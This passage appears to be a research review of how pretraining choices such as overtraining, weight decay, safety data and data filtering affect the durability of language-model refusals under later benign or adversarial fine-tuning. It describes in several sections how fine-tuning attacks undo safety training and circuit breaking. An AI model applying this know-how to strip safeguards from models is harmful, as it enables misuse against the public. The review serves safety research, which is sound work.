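In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six OLMo-1B checkpoints on the answers that human raters preferred in Anthropic-HH. They tried seven learning rates on each checkpoint and kept the rate with the best AlpacaEval score, which they measured by comparing the model's answers with those of a reference model that had the same architecture and fine-tuning data.

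Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2 per cent lower on a test of school science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this decline catastrophic overtraining, and they saw a similar one with another instruction dataset. When they instead fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining led to a greater loss of general skills but no decline on the image task.

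The decline seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a ratio not far below 2,500. However, a decline in one small model can't show that the threshold grows in proportion to model size.

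Anthropic-HH includes harmlessness dialogues, so this experiment was partly safety fine-tuning, but the scores don't show whether the later checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests. It could even have refused more, since a model that also refuses some harmless requests would score lower on AlpacaEval.

### Equal changes, growing damage

To remove the difference in final learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights, keeping its size the same however long the model had trained.

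This noise raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, by more the longer the model had been pretrained. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the model with noise added still got better with more pretraining. Later, the increase in sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and the model with noise added got worse. With more noise, this reversal came earlier in pretraining.

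Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. At a given fine-tuning learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but models with longer pretraining forgot more. Lowering the rate reduced the forgetting, though sometimes the model then learned the new task less well. Even at the best rate for the new task, the model with the longest pretraining predicted web text worse after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. On two classification tasks, it also did worse at the new task itself.

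A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. In it, the product of two d × d matrices learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If random noise with variance γ² is then added to every weight, the loss rises by 2dγ²σ for each learned pattern. For d = 100 and γ² = 0.01, learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the loss by 9 and the noise adds back 6, for a net reduction of 3. With a pattern of strength 1, the reduction is only 1 and the noise adds 2. Longer training eventually reaches patterns so weak that learning them raises the loss after noise is added. Training in this model involves no gradient noise, so overtraining can happen without it.

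Curvature accounts for only part of the growing sensitivity. Springer and colleagues found that a quadratic approximation predicted the loss well for small changes to the weights, but the loss rose much more than predicted for larger changes, including those made by fine-tuning. In Watts and colleagues' models, the forgetting formula mostly overestimated the increase, so it can predict either too little or too much forgetting.

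### More tokens or more annealing

Rofin and colleagues challenge the idea that the number of tokens causes overtraining. They estimated sharpness in checkpoints from five released models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus, used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) learning rate schedule. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

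They then fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints for a fixed number of steps. Forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining, and so did the drift of the model's internal representations. If the number of pretraining tokens alone were responsible, both should have grown steadily during the long phase when the learning rate was constant. The researchers conclude that learning-rate decay drives overtraining, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Developers often change the training data when decay begins, which could also contribute.

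The small models that Springer and colleagues trained don't separate the effect of more pretraining tokens from the effect of more steps at low learning rates. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the cosine schedule stretched with the length of the run. With 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the shortest run took about 15,000 steps and the longest about 490,000, so the longest run also spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues found that longer annealing increased forgetting even when the total number of tokens stayed the same.

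The quantization tests by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of pretraining length and annealing. The error after annealing hardly depended on the length of pretraining, which favours annealing as the main cause, at least for damage from rounding. A similar test for fine-tuning would extend the constant learning-rate phase while keeping the number of annealing steps fixed.

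### Springing back to pretrained behaviour

Research on overtraining looks at the skills that fine-tuning destroys. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, instead studied how further training undoes earlier fine-tuning. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning they resist alignment at first and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour afterwards.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because likely tokens get short codes. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it achieves the best overall compression by favouring the largest source of data. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data and a small third dataset is added, compression worsens roughly 100,000 times as fast for the alignment data as for the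 pretraining data. They compare this to two connected springs under the same force, where the softer one stretches more.

The theorem describes a model that compresses all the datasets together, and it doesn't include the order of training, the optimizer, the learning rate or gradient noise. It also fits poorly with the evidence on overtraining. Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining made the loss on pretraining text more sensitive to a small amount of fine-tuning. If the damage to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size, the loss should become less sensitive.

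To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saving each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 on the safety data. The two directions also used different target answers, so if the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, that alone would lower the loss.

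The test for a return to pretrained behaviour is closer to adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and used a separate model to score the safety of their responses. Models trained on more safe answers scored better before the unsafe training, but their scores then fell faster and they ended up less safe. The decline later slowed. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

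This result suggests that more safety examples don't necessarily make refusals harder to remove. That is surprising, because the theorem seems to imply that alignment from a larger dataset should be harder to undo. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the extra training having moved the model further from its pretrained behaviour, so it had further to spring back.

They also tested whether model size and longer pretraining strengthen the effect. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger models lost their safe behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. The same happened with later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released copies at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama results are the most direct evidence on whether longer pretraining makes safety training easier to undo, but they come from three checkpoints of one model and have the usual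 weakness of such comparisons. They could also arise because the same weight update changes a later checkpoint's behaviour more, so that a few hundred unsafe examples do more damage whether or not anything pulls the model back towards pretraining.

### Other explanations for the reversal

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduces the rapid reversal but explains it without reference to the amount of pretraining data. Each step of supervised fine-tuning makes the model's current outputs less likely and the training answers more likely. If nearly all of a model's refusals begin with the same words, the decrease in probability is concentrated on those few words, and refusal weakens quickly.

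In the simplest version of their theory, the strength of this rebound is

−a × (sum of squared probabilities of next tokens in aligned answers) + (1 − a) × (the same sum for non-aligned answers),

where a is the chance of an aligned answer and a negative value means a push away from alignment. Suppose a is 0.9 and non-aligned answers are equally likely to start with any of ten tokens, so their sum is 0.1. If every refusal starts with the same token, the sum for refusals is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is only −0.08. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues saw stronger reversals when they had aligned the model with less varied data.

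The formula works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should also be easy to realign. The researchers also found that a model that had lost its safety training relearned it faster than it had first learned it. Some trace of the earlier training must remain, since a model that had simply returned to its pretrained state wouldn't relearn faster.

The data used in later training also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples and attributes most of the reversion to those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the target answers.

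Elasticity, the pull back towards pretraining, also suggests that a model pretrained on examples of better behaviour should fall back to better behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI. That model started out less misaligned, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice, and their worst answers were about equally extreme. This doesn't disprove elasticity, since the bad advice may have outweighed any pull from pretraining. But it does mean that we can't predict how harmful fine-tuning will change a model only from what it learned in pretraining.

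### Pretraining runs that differ only by chance

A difference between two base models means little unless we know how much models vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure this by extending the Pythia family of open models to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same settings and about 300 billion tokens of text. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

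Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except that two of the ten runs at the largest size had loss spikes and finished with unusually low scores. With only one run per setting, a researcher could easily mistake such a low score for an effect of the setting.

Seeds with similar accuracy also differed on many individual answers. On two science tests, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, two models that choose each of four options equally often would give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues tested only base models, so their results don't show how much refusals would vary after fine-tuning.

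Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned some of these models, though not for safety. They trained a 160-million-parameter "teacher" to favour a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers and checked whether it had picked up the preference. Some pairs of models had the same starting weights but different data orders, while others had the same data order but different starting weights.

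A run counts as successful if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column gives the typical increase in the animal's probability among successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
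| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

The models in the second row started from the same weights and trained on the same text with the same batch size and learning rate, so they differed mainly in which examples shared a batch. The resulting difference in random gradient errors was enough to change how a model responded to the same fine-tuning data. The particular errors in a pretraining run can therefore have a lasting effect, but this doesn't show that larger or smaller errors would make a model better or worse at learning to refuse.

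The task was also unusual because the numbers carried a hidden signal that worked best on a closely matched model, whereas safety examples teach refusal openly. No one appears to have given the same safety fine-tuning to models that differ only in their pretraining seed and compared their refusals. Such a study would also have to repeat the fine-tuning on each model, because results vary between runs even when the starting model is the same.

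### Safety training after long pretraining

Small models with thousands of pretraining tokens per parameter probably need gentler safety fine-tuning to keep their general skills, and sharpness-aware training may also help. There is weaker evidence that these models' safety behaviour is easier to remove, and almost none on whether they learn refusal more slowly. The effect on general skills may not appear in large models with fewer tokens per parameter.

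These results don't show whether gradient noise helps or harms. Later checkpoints are usually more fragile, even though longer runs accumulate more noise. If noise steadily moved models towards flatter regions, later checkpoints might be expected to be more robust. Noise could still have helped, because the same models might have become even more fragile without it, and the falling learning rate could have hidden the benefit.

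Starting several new runs from a single checkpoint avoids much of this confusion. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one Pythia-1B checkpoint on a further 500 million tokens, using web text for one copy and safety-related text for the other. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused about equally often, but they diverged under later training. The difference came from the data, since that was what the experiment varied. An experiment on noise could use the same text for both copies and change only the batch size, but it would have to continue past the first round of safety fine-tuning, because the difference in this study appeared only after that.

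## Experiments that measure safety after a change in pretraining

A few experiments change something in pretraining and then test how the model handles harmful requests, or a simplified stand-in for them. The closest to a test of optimizer noise varies weight decay, which affects how long noise stays in the weights. Its results suggest that stronger weight decay helps models learn to refuse, but it didn't test whether the refusals last. The other experiments keep the optimizer fixed and change the pretraining text or its order. They give some idea of how much pretraining can matter for safety, but they don't test the effect of noise.

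### Weight decay and learning to refuse

Han and colleagues compared 38 base models in five groups. Models in the same group had the same architecture, training text, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but different weight decay. For each group, the table gives the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss and the one with the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

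| Model group | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay values tried | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

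Most developers use a weight decay of 0.1. In every group, a higher value gave better results after fine-tuning, even where it made the base model worse. In the OLMo-2 models with 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706 and lowered the average score on five general tests from 61 to 56 per cent. The model with the higher weight decay still did better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

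For the safety experiment, Han and colleagues used 32 of the base models. They mixed 20,000 general instructions with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, so the safety examples made up 1.5 to 9 per cent of the data. Each model trained for three passes over its mixture, about 1,000 steps in total, and then answered 100 harmful prompts. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4.

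The paper includes safety among the tasks on which models with more than the default weight decay did better. A later summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), describes the evidence as consistent across all the researchers' tasks and settings. But neither account states in its text how far the harmfulness scores fell or whether they fell with every increase in weight decay.

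With only 100 prompts, a small difference between two models' average scores would mean little. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 1, each model's average would have a standard error of 0.1, and two equally safe models could easily differ by 0.2. A difference in the same direction across all five groups would be more convincing than a difference in any one group. But in two of the groups, the model with the default weight decay came from an earlier project, so its training may have differed in other small ways.

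The test also used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether higher weight decay helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How weight decay changes the effect of noise

Weight decay is not gradient noise. At any given set of weights, raising it leaves the random error in the batch gradient unchanged. But it affects how long that error influences the model. AdamW's two updates combine to

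new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × u,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the rescaled gradient. Every later step shrinks the contribution of an earlier update by the same small fraction, so after 1/(ηλ) steps only about 37 per cent of it remains.

At the OLMo-2 models' peak learning rate of 0.0004, an update shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size after 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, and after 2,500 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. In the shorter runs, which lasted about 14,300 steps, roughly three-quarters of an update from the start would remain at the end with the lower weight decay, but only about 4 per cent with the higher one, allowing for the changing learning rate. With the higher weight decay, the final weights therefore depend on fewer batches, and the random errors from those batches average out less, as they would if each batch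 were smaller.

This may also explain why the best weight decay was lower in the longer OLMo-2 runs, which took about 100,000 steps. In those runs, even the default weight decay gave a timescale of only a quarter of the run's length.

Weight decay also changes the size of each step relative to the weights. Suppose noise dominates the updates and u has a typical size of 1. The weights grow through random steps and shrink through weight decay until the two effects balance, at a typical size of √(η/2λ). Each step then changes a weight by a fraction of about √(2ηλ), or 0.9 per cent for a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.8 per cent for 1.0. The shorter runs ended before reaching this balance at a weight decay of 0.1, so the actual difference may have been smaller.

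Stronger weight decay produces smaller weights, as Han and colleagues confirmed in their OLMo-2 models. This may explain the gain in plasticity, because a fine-tuning step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more. Stronger weight decay might then work much like a higher fine-tuning learning rate. To test whether the benefit depended on the fine-tuning settings, the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay on two reasoning datasets. Models pretrained with higher weight decay still did better when each model used its best settings, so step size is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers didn't repeat this test for safety.

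They also found that higher weight decay led to other changes, which a smaller batch might not produce. Simple classifiers could more easily identify the sentiment and topic of a text from the models' internal signals. The gap between the models' losses on training text and unseen text was also smaller. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the number of patterns needed to account for 95 per cent of the total strength of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. Any of these changes could make fine-tuning easier, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effects.

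Han and colleagues tested how well models learned safe behaviour but did not test how well they kept it. Some of the more plastic models lost more of their general skills during fine-tuning, although they also tended to have higher general scores afterwards. A model that learns refusal quickly might also unlearn it quickly. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made models more resistant to rounding errors. It is hard to predict from these results whether refusals would last longer.

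### Safety data and benign fine-tuning

More evidence exists on how the pretraining text affects safety after later training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the same optimizer settings throughout. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Some models trained on this material from the start, some only after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and some never. Until the safety material was introduced, the models trained only on text judged safe.

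All the models then received the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. Before and after the mathematics training, the researchers used four sets of requests to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

The schedules differed most clearly after the mathematics training. With ordinary sampling of answers, the models that first saw safety data after 20 per cent of pretraining kept their safe behaviour best. Before the mathematics training, starting after 20 or 60 per cent worked best. The paper's overall advice is to introduce safety data early, but these results only partly support this.

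Starting from the beginning of pretraining worked best with a different way of generating answers. In one version of the experiment, harmful pretraining text had a special tag inserted throughout. When generating an answer, the model could then consider ten possible continuations at a time and discard the five most likely to lead to the tag. Starting early probably helps because the model has longer to learn what the tag means.

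Models that started seeing safety material earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and amount. Amount alone can't explain why models that started 20 per cent of the way through pretraining sometimes did better than those that started at the beginning, but chance might. The reported variation comes from sampling several answers from each model, not from repeating the pretraining runs.

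More safety data did not make the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, models that saw the safety data earlier were slightly more likely to answer such requests. The safety gains are therefore less likely to have come simply from refusing everything. However, the researchers did not report broader tests of knowledge or reasoning.

Such tests matter because safety pretraining can greatly weaken a model's other abilities. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM, a released model with 1.7 billion parameters that saw safety material throughout pretraining, with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size. Both were fairly safe after the same safety fine-tuning. Training on school mathematics then raised SmolLM2's average attack success rate by 11.58 percentage points, while SafeLM remained much safer. But SafeLM averaged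 only 27.42 per cent on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

Some of SafeLM's apparent safety could therefore reflect weak general ability, since a less capable model may give harmful answers too poor to count as successful attacks. Shang and colleagues reduced this problem by training SmolLM2 to imitate SafeLM. SmolLM2 generated its own responses to prompts from the safety material and was trained to match SafeLM's probabilities for each next token. After the usual safety fine-tuning, this version of SmolLM2 averaged 48.20 per cent on the three tests. The same mathematics training raised its attack success rate by only 5.00 points.

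The extra training therefore removed more than half of the increase without any change to SmolLM2's own pretraining. This means that the durability of refusals depends at least partly on later training. If an optimizer setting in pretraining made refusals less durable, later training might compensate for it. A test of pretraining noise would have to use the same safety fine-tuning for every model, and its result might not hold for a different fine-tuning method.

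### Why early learning might last

Behaviours other than refusal may also last longer when a model is first trained on them during pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect with music and general instructions. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained it on one of these subjects and then fine-tuned it on another. In some runs, they mixed part of the music or instruction data into pretraining.

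In one experiment, the second stage used 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music data, equivalent to at most about 3 per cent of the pretraining text, and continued until the model stopped improving. Seeing music data in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music at the end of that stage. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models that had seen more of it in pretraining had a lower loss on music.

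Those models had also seen more music data overall, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music example exactly once, in either pretraining or the second stage. Moving examples into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage, but better after the chemistry training. Timing therefore mattered even when the amount of data stayed the same. Early exposure also helped with instruction data and in a one-billion-parameter model, although some of these comparisons did not hold the total amount of data fixed.

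The Pythia-1B copies in *Similar Models Learn Differently* showed the same pattern in refusal, which is another reason to continue tests of optimizer noise past the first round of safety fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simple two-layer network that learns patterns in order of strength. Some patterns appear only in the second-stage data. If such a pattern has strength β and the second-stage data makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength during pretraining is αβ. For example, a pattern of strength 20 that appears in 1 per cent of the data has an effective strength of 0.2, so a network that learns everything above 0.1 during pretraining will learn it.

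Without early exposure, the network never starts to learn the pattern. In the second stage, it has to adjust patterns it also uses for other tasks, and later fine-tuning overwrites those adjustments. With early exposure, it can store part of the new skill separately, where the later data doesn't affect it.

This protection depends on the assumption that the later data never uses the separate patterns. That is plausible for benign fine-tuning on mathematics, which rarely involves harmful requests. Adversarial fine-tuning does use such requests, so the theory doesn't predict protection against it. The theory also doesn't model gradient noise, and the experiments measured loss rather than refusal.

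In the second stage, mixing in a little of the original web text also helped the smaller models, as did dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal signals during training. Dropout adds a kind of noise, but its benefit is not evidence for smaller pretraining batches, because dropout acts inside the network and Feng and colleagues used it after pretraining.

### Separate circuits for refusal

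In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of very small models to see how the order of training affects refusal. They trained two-layer transformers on two tasks: copying the first symbol of a short string and copying the last. A few solved examples showed the model which task to do. In balanced training, both tasks were equally common throughout. In imbalanced training, one task's share of the training examples started at 90 per cent and fell steadily to 50 per cent.

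The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task while still doing the other. After balanced training, the models also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep, much more than they did after imbalanced training. The effect was the same whichever task came first.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes the information it normally carries. In models with balanced training, accuracy fell on both tasks, to 52 per cent on one and 43 per cent on the other. In models with imbalanced training, accuracy fell to 2 per cent on the first-symbol task but stayed at 99 per cent on the last-symbol task. The imbalanced models had learned to handle the tasks in partly separate circuits, so a change to one was less likely to affect the other.

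The researchers found a related result in an artificial language whose sentences could follow or break a set of rules. When rule-following sentences were more common early in pretraining, models followed the rules more reliably after fine-tuning on rule-following sentences alone. The researchers call rule-breaking sentences "misaligned", but these sentences contain nothing harmful, so the experiment is a simplified model of safety training and doesn't test safety training itself.

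The copying experiment also shows how strongly chance can affect a small model. The 100 runs with balanced training differed only in their random seeds, but only 22 of them learned to solve new examples. The other 78 had low training losses but mostly failed on new examples, which suggests that they had memorized their training data. All 100 runs with imbalanced training learned to solve new examples.

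That variation comes from the starting weights as well as the noise from random batches. The main experiments also reused 20,000 training sequences many times, and earlier evidence suggests that noise matters more when data repeats. The result makes it more plausible that noise has a lasting effect in such settings, but it is weak evidence of how often large language models reach different solutions by chance.

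### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Removing information from the training data before a model can learn it gives the strongest resistance to adversarial fine-tuning. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a final annealing stage. They trained some models on all the text and others on a version without documents on potentially dangerous biology.

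The strongest filter removed any document containing at least two technical terms from a set list. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage and 9.4 per cent from the annealing stage. A more selective version used a small language model to check flagged documents in the annealing stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining data more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

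The researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46 per cent accuracy on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder version that made the model judge each possible answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

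The attack trained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. After about 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had less knowledge of that material than the unfiltered one. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful material. It worked well at first but was much easier to undo than filtering.

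Benign fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles showed the same difference. It quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. To undo a safeguard added after pretraining, an attacker only has to recover knowledge the model already has, whereas a filtered model has to be taught that knowledge from scratch.

This advantage does not extend to refusal. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never learned to act as chat assistants, and the tests measured what they knew, not whether they would refuse to help. The filtered models could answer questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the passage with the questions.

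Filtering is also a poor guide to what optimizer noise could do. Changing the batch size leaves the same facts in the training text, so an attacker would probably find most of the relevant knowledge already in the model. Noise might affect how well a model remembers rare facts, or how easily fine-tuning changes its refusals, but there is little reason to expect as much resistance to attack as *Deep Ignorance* reported.

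### How large an optimizer effect might be

These experiments can't be ranked by the size of their effects because they use different measures. A harmfulness score from 0 to 4 can't be compared with a loss on music data or accuracy on biology questions. Attack success rates are closer to what a developer wants to know, but they still depend on the prompts, the judge and the fine-tuning.

In Shang and colleagues' experiments, imitating a safety-pretrained model reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning by 6.6 percentage points, using a large amount of targeted safety material. A change in batch size adds no information about safety, so a much larger effect under similar conditions would be surprising. The effect may not be zero, though, because the weight decay experiments changed how well models learned without changing the text.

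An effect of a few points would be hard to detect. The 5-point spread that Cao and colleagues typically found between fine-tuning seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about four fine-tuning runs from each of two base models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6.6-point difference, and about 35 runs from each to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

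They would also have to repeat the pretraining with different seeds. None of the papers on the larger experiments here reports doing so for its safety results. The lack of repeats is more of a problem for the smaller differences between schedules that Sam and colleagues found than for *Deep Ignorance*, where the effect was large and two different filters produced it.

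## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

A flatter base model loses less of its general ability when fine-tuning changes its weights, but this doesn't imply that its refusals last longer, because refusal comes mostly from later training. Studies of models that have already had safety training give a better idea of where refusal is fragile, and they show that the settings of the later fine-tuning matter a great deal. None of these studies varied gradient noise in pretraining, so any link between that noise and how long refusals last is an inference.

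### Which loss has to be flat

The quadratic formula for forgetting works for any loss near a minimum, including the refusal loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to suitable refusals of harmful requests. If later fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the refusal loss rises by about ½ΔᵀRΔ, where R is the matrix of its second derivatives after safety training. The pretraining experiments measured curvature on ordinary text before safety training, not R.

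As an invented example, suppose later fine-tuning moves two models a distance of 0.1 in the same direction. Along that direction, the first model has a curvature of 1 for ordinary text and 50 for refusals, while the second has 4 and 10. The loss on ordinary text rises by 0.005 in the first model and 0.02 in the second, but the refusal loss rises by 0.25 in the first and only 0.05 in the second. The first model is flatter on ordinary text but loses more of its refusals. This calculation lets the two curvatures vary independently, though in practice they may be related because the same weights affect both behaviours.

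An attacker wants to lower a third loss, the one on harmful answers. Safety training leaves this loss high, so the model is on a slope rather than at a minimum. How easily an attacker can lower the loss depends on both how steep the slope is and how it curves.

### What a flatter base model might do

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they gave flatter and sharper base models the same safety training and then tried to remove the models' refusals. The predictions below are therefore inferences, and they conflict.

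If safety fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the model may stay in the flat region it reached in pretraining. That region may be flat for refusals as well as for ordinary text, in which case later fine-tuning would disturb refusals less.

Flatness may instead preserve the base model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. A flat base model tends to keep its old behaviour when disturbed, and safety fine-tuning is itself a disturbance. That old behaviour includes continuing a harmful request as readily as any other text. Safety fine-tuning might then add only a shallow tendency to refuse, leaving the old behaviour intact, and later training could easily bring that behaviour back, much as Ji and colleagues' theory of reversion suggests.

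It is also possible that flatness in pretraining makes no difference, because safety training creates its own curvature wherever it starts.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give a reason to think flatness could even help an attacker. Gradient descent needs small steps where curvature is high, which slows later training, but it can take larger steps and remain stable where the landscape is flat. For the fastest method they analyse, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature. A model with a quarter of that curvature could then relearn harmful behaviour in half as many steps.

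Ordinary pretraining choices probably change curvature too little to have much effect on how easily later fine-tuning undoes safety training. Rosati and colleagues blocked retraining only by raising curvature enormously, and smaller increases sometimes sped it up. They also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo this kind of protection. None of the earlier defences they tested withstood retraining across a range of learning rates, so a defence that works at one learning rate may fail at another.

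### Sharp directions and the fourth power

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of how harmless training damages refusals. (The lead author, Max Springer, is not the Springer who led the study of overtraining.) The paper measures damage as the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. For a small weight change Δ, this fall is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, replaces R in the formula above. F measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's answers.

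The theory starts from the fact that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals within a few dozen steps. This is puzzling because, if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions, harmless training should almost always miss them. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and zero in all the others. A random update would then do, on average, a hundred-millionth of the damage of an equally long update along one of the ten.

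Max Springer and colleagues resolve the puzzle with three conditions:

- Refusal depends on a small number of sharply curved directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient is at first nearly perpendicular to those directions, so the early updates do little harm.
- The fine-tuning loss curves in a way that turns later updates towards them, which the paper calls curvature coupling.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a harmless weight and y one that refusal depends on. The fine-tuning loss is −x + xy, the refusal loss is 4y², and both weights start at zero. At first the gradient points only along x, so training increases x but does not change y. Once x is above zero, the term xy pushes y downwards, more strongly as x grows. After a short training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), x is about t and y is about −t²/2, so the refusal loss is about t⁴.

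Doubling the training time multiplies this damage by 16. The refusal loss is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and about 0.026 at t = 0.4. If the gradient had pointed along y from the start, the loss would have been larger at first but would have grown only with the square of the time. With fourth-power growth, a model looks safe for a while and then deteriorates quickly.

The general theorem gives a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8 early in training, where γ measures the coupling and gives more weight to sharper directions. This suggests that a flat base model could help regardless of the curvature of the refusal loss. The coupling comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and if the fine-tuning data resembles pretraining text, a model that is flat on one may be flat on the other. Halving the xy term in the example would cut the damage to a quarter. The paper doesn't consider pretraining, so the benefit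 of a flat base model is also an inference here.

The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model gives exactly the answers its developers want before fine-tuning, although an appendix extends the results to weaker conditions. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, which excludes gradient noise and Adam. The result holds only near the starting weights and only if all three conditions are met, so the paper's description of the damage as "inevitable" is too strong for fine-tuning in general.

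### Tests of the theory

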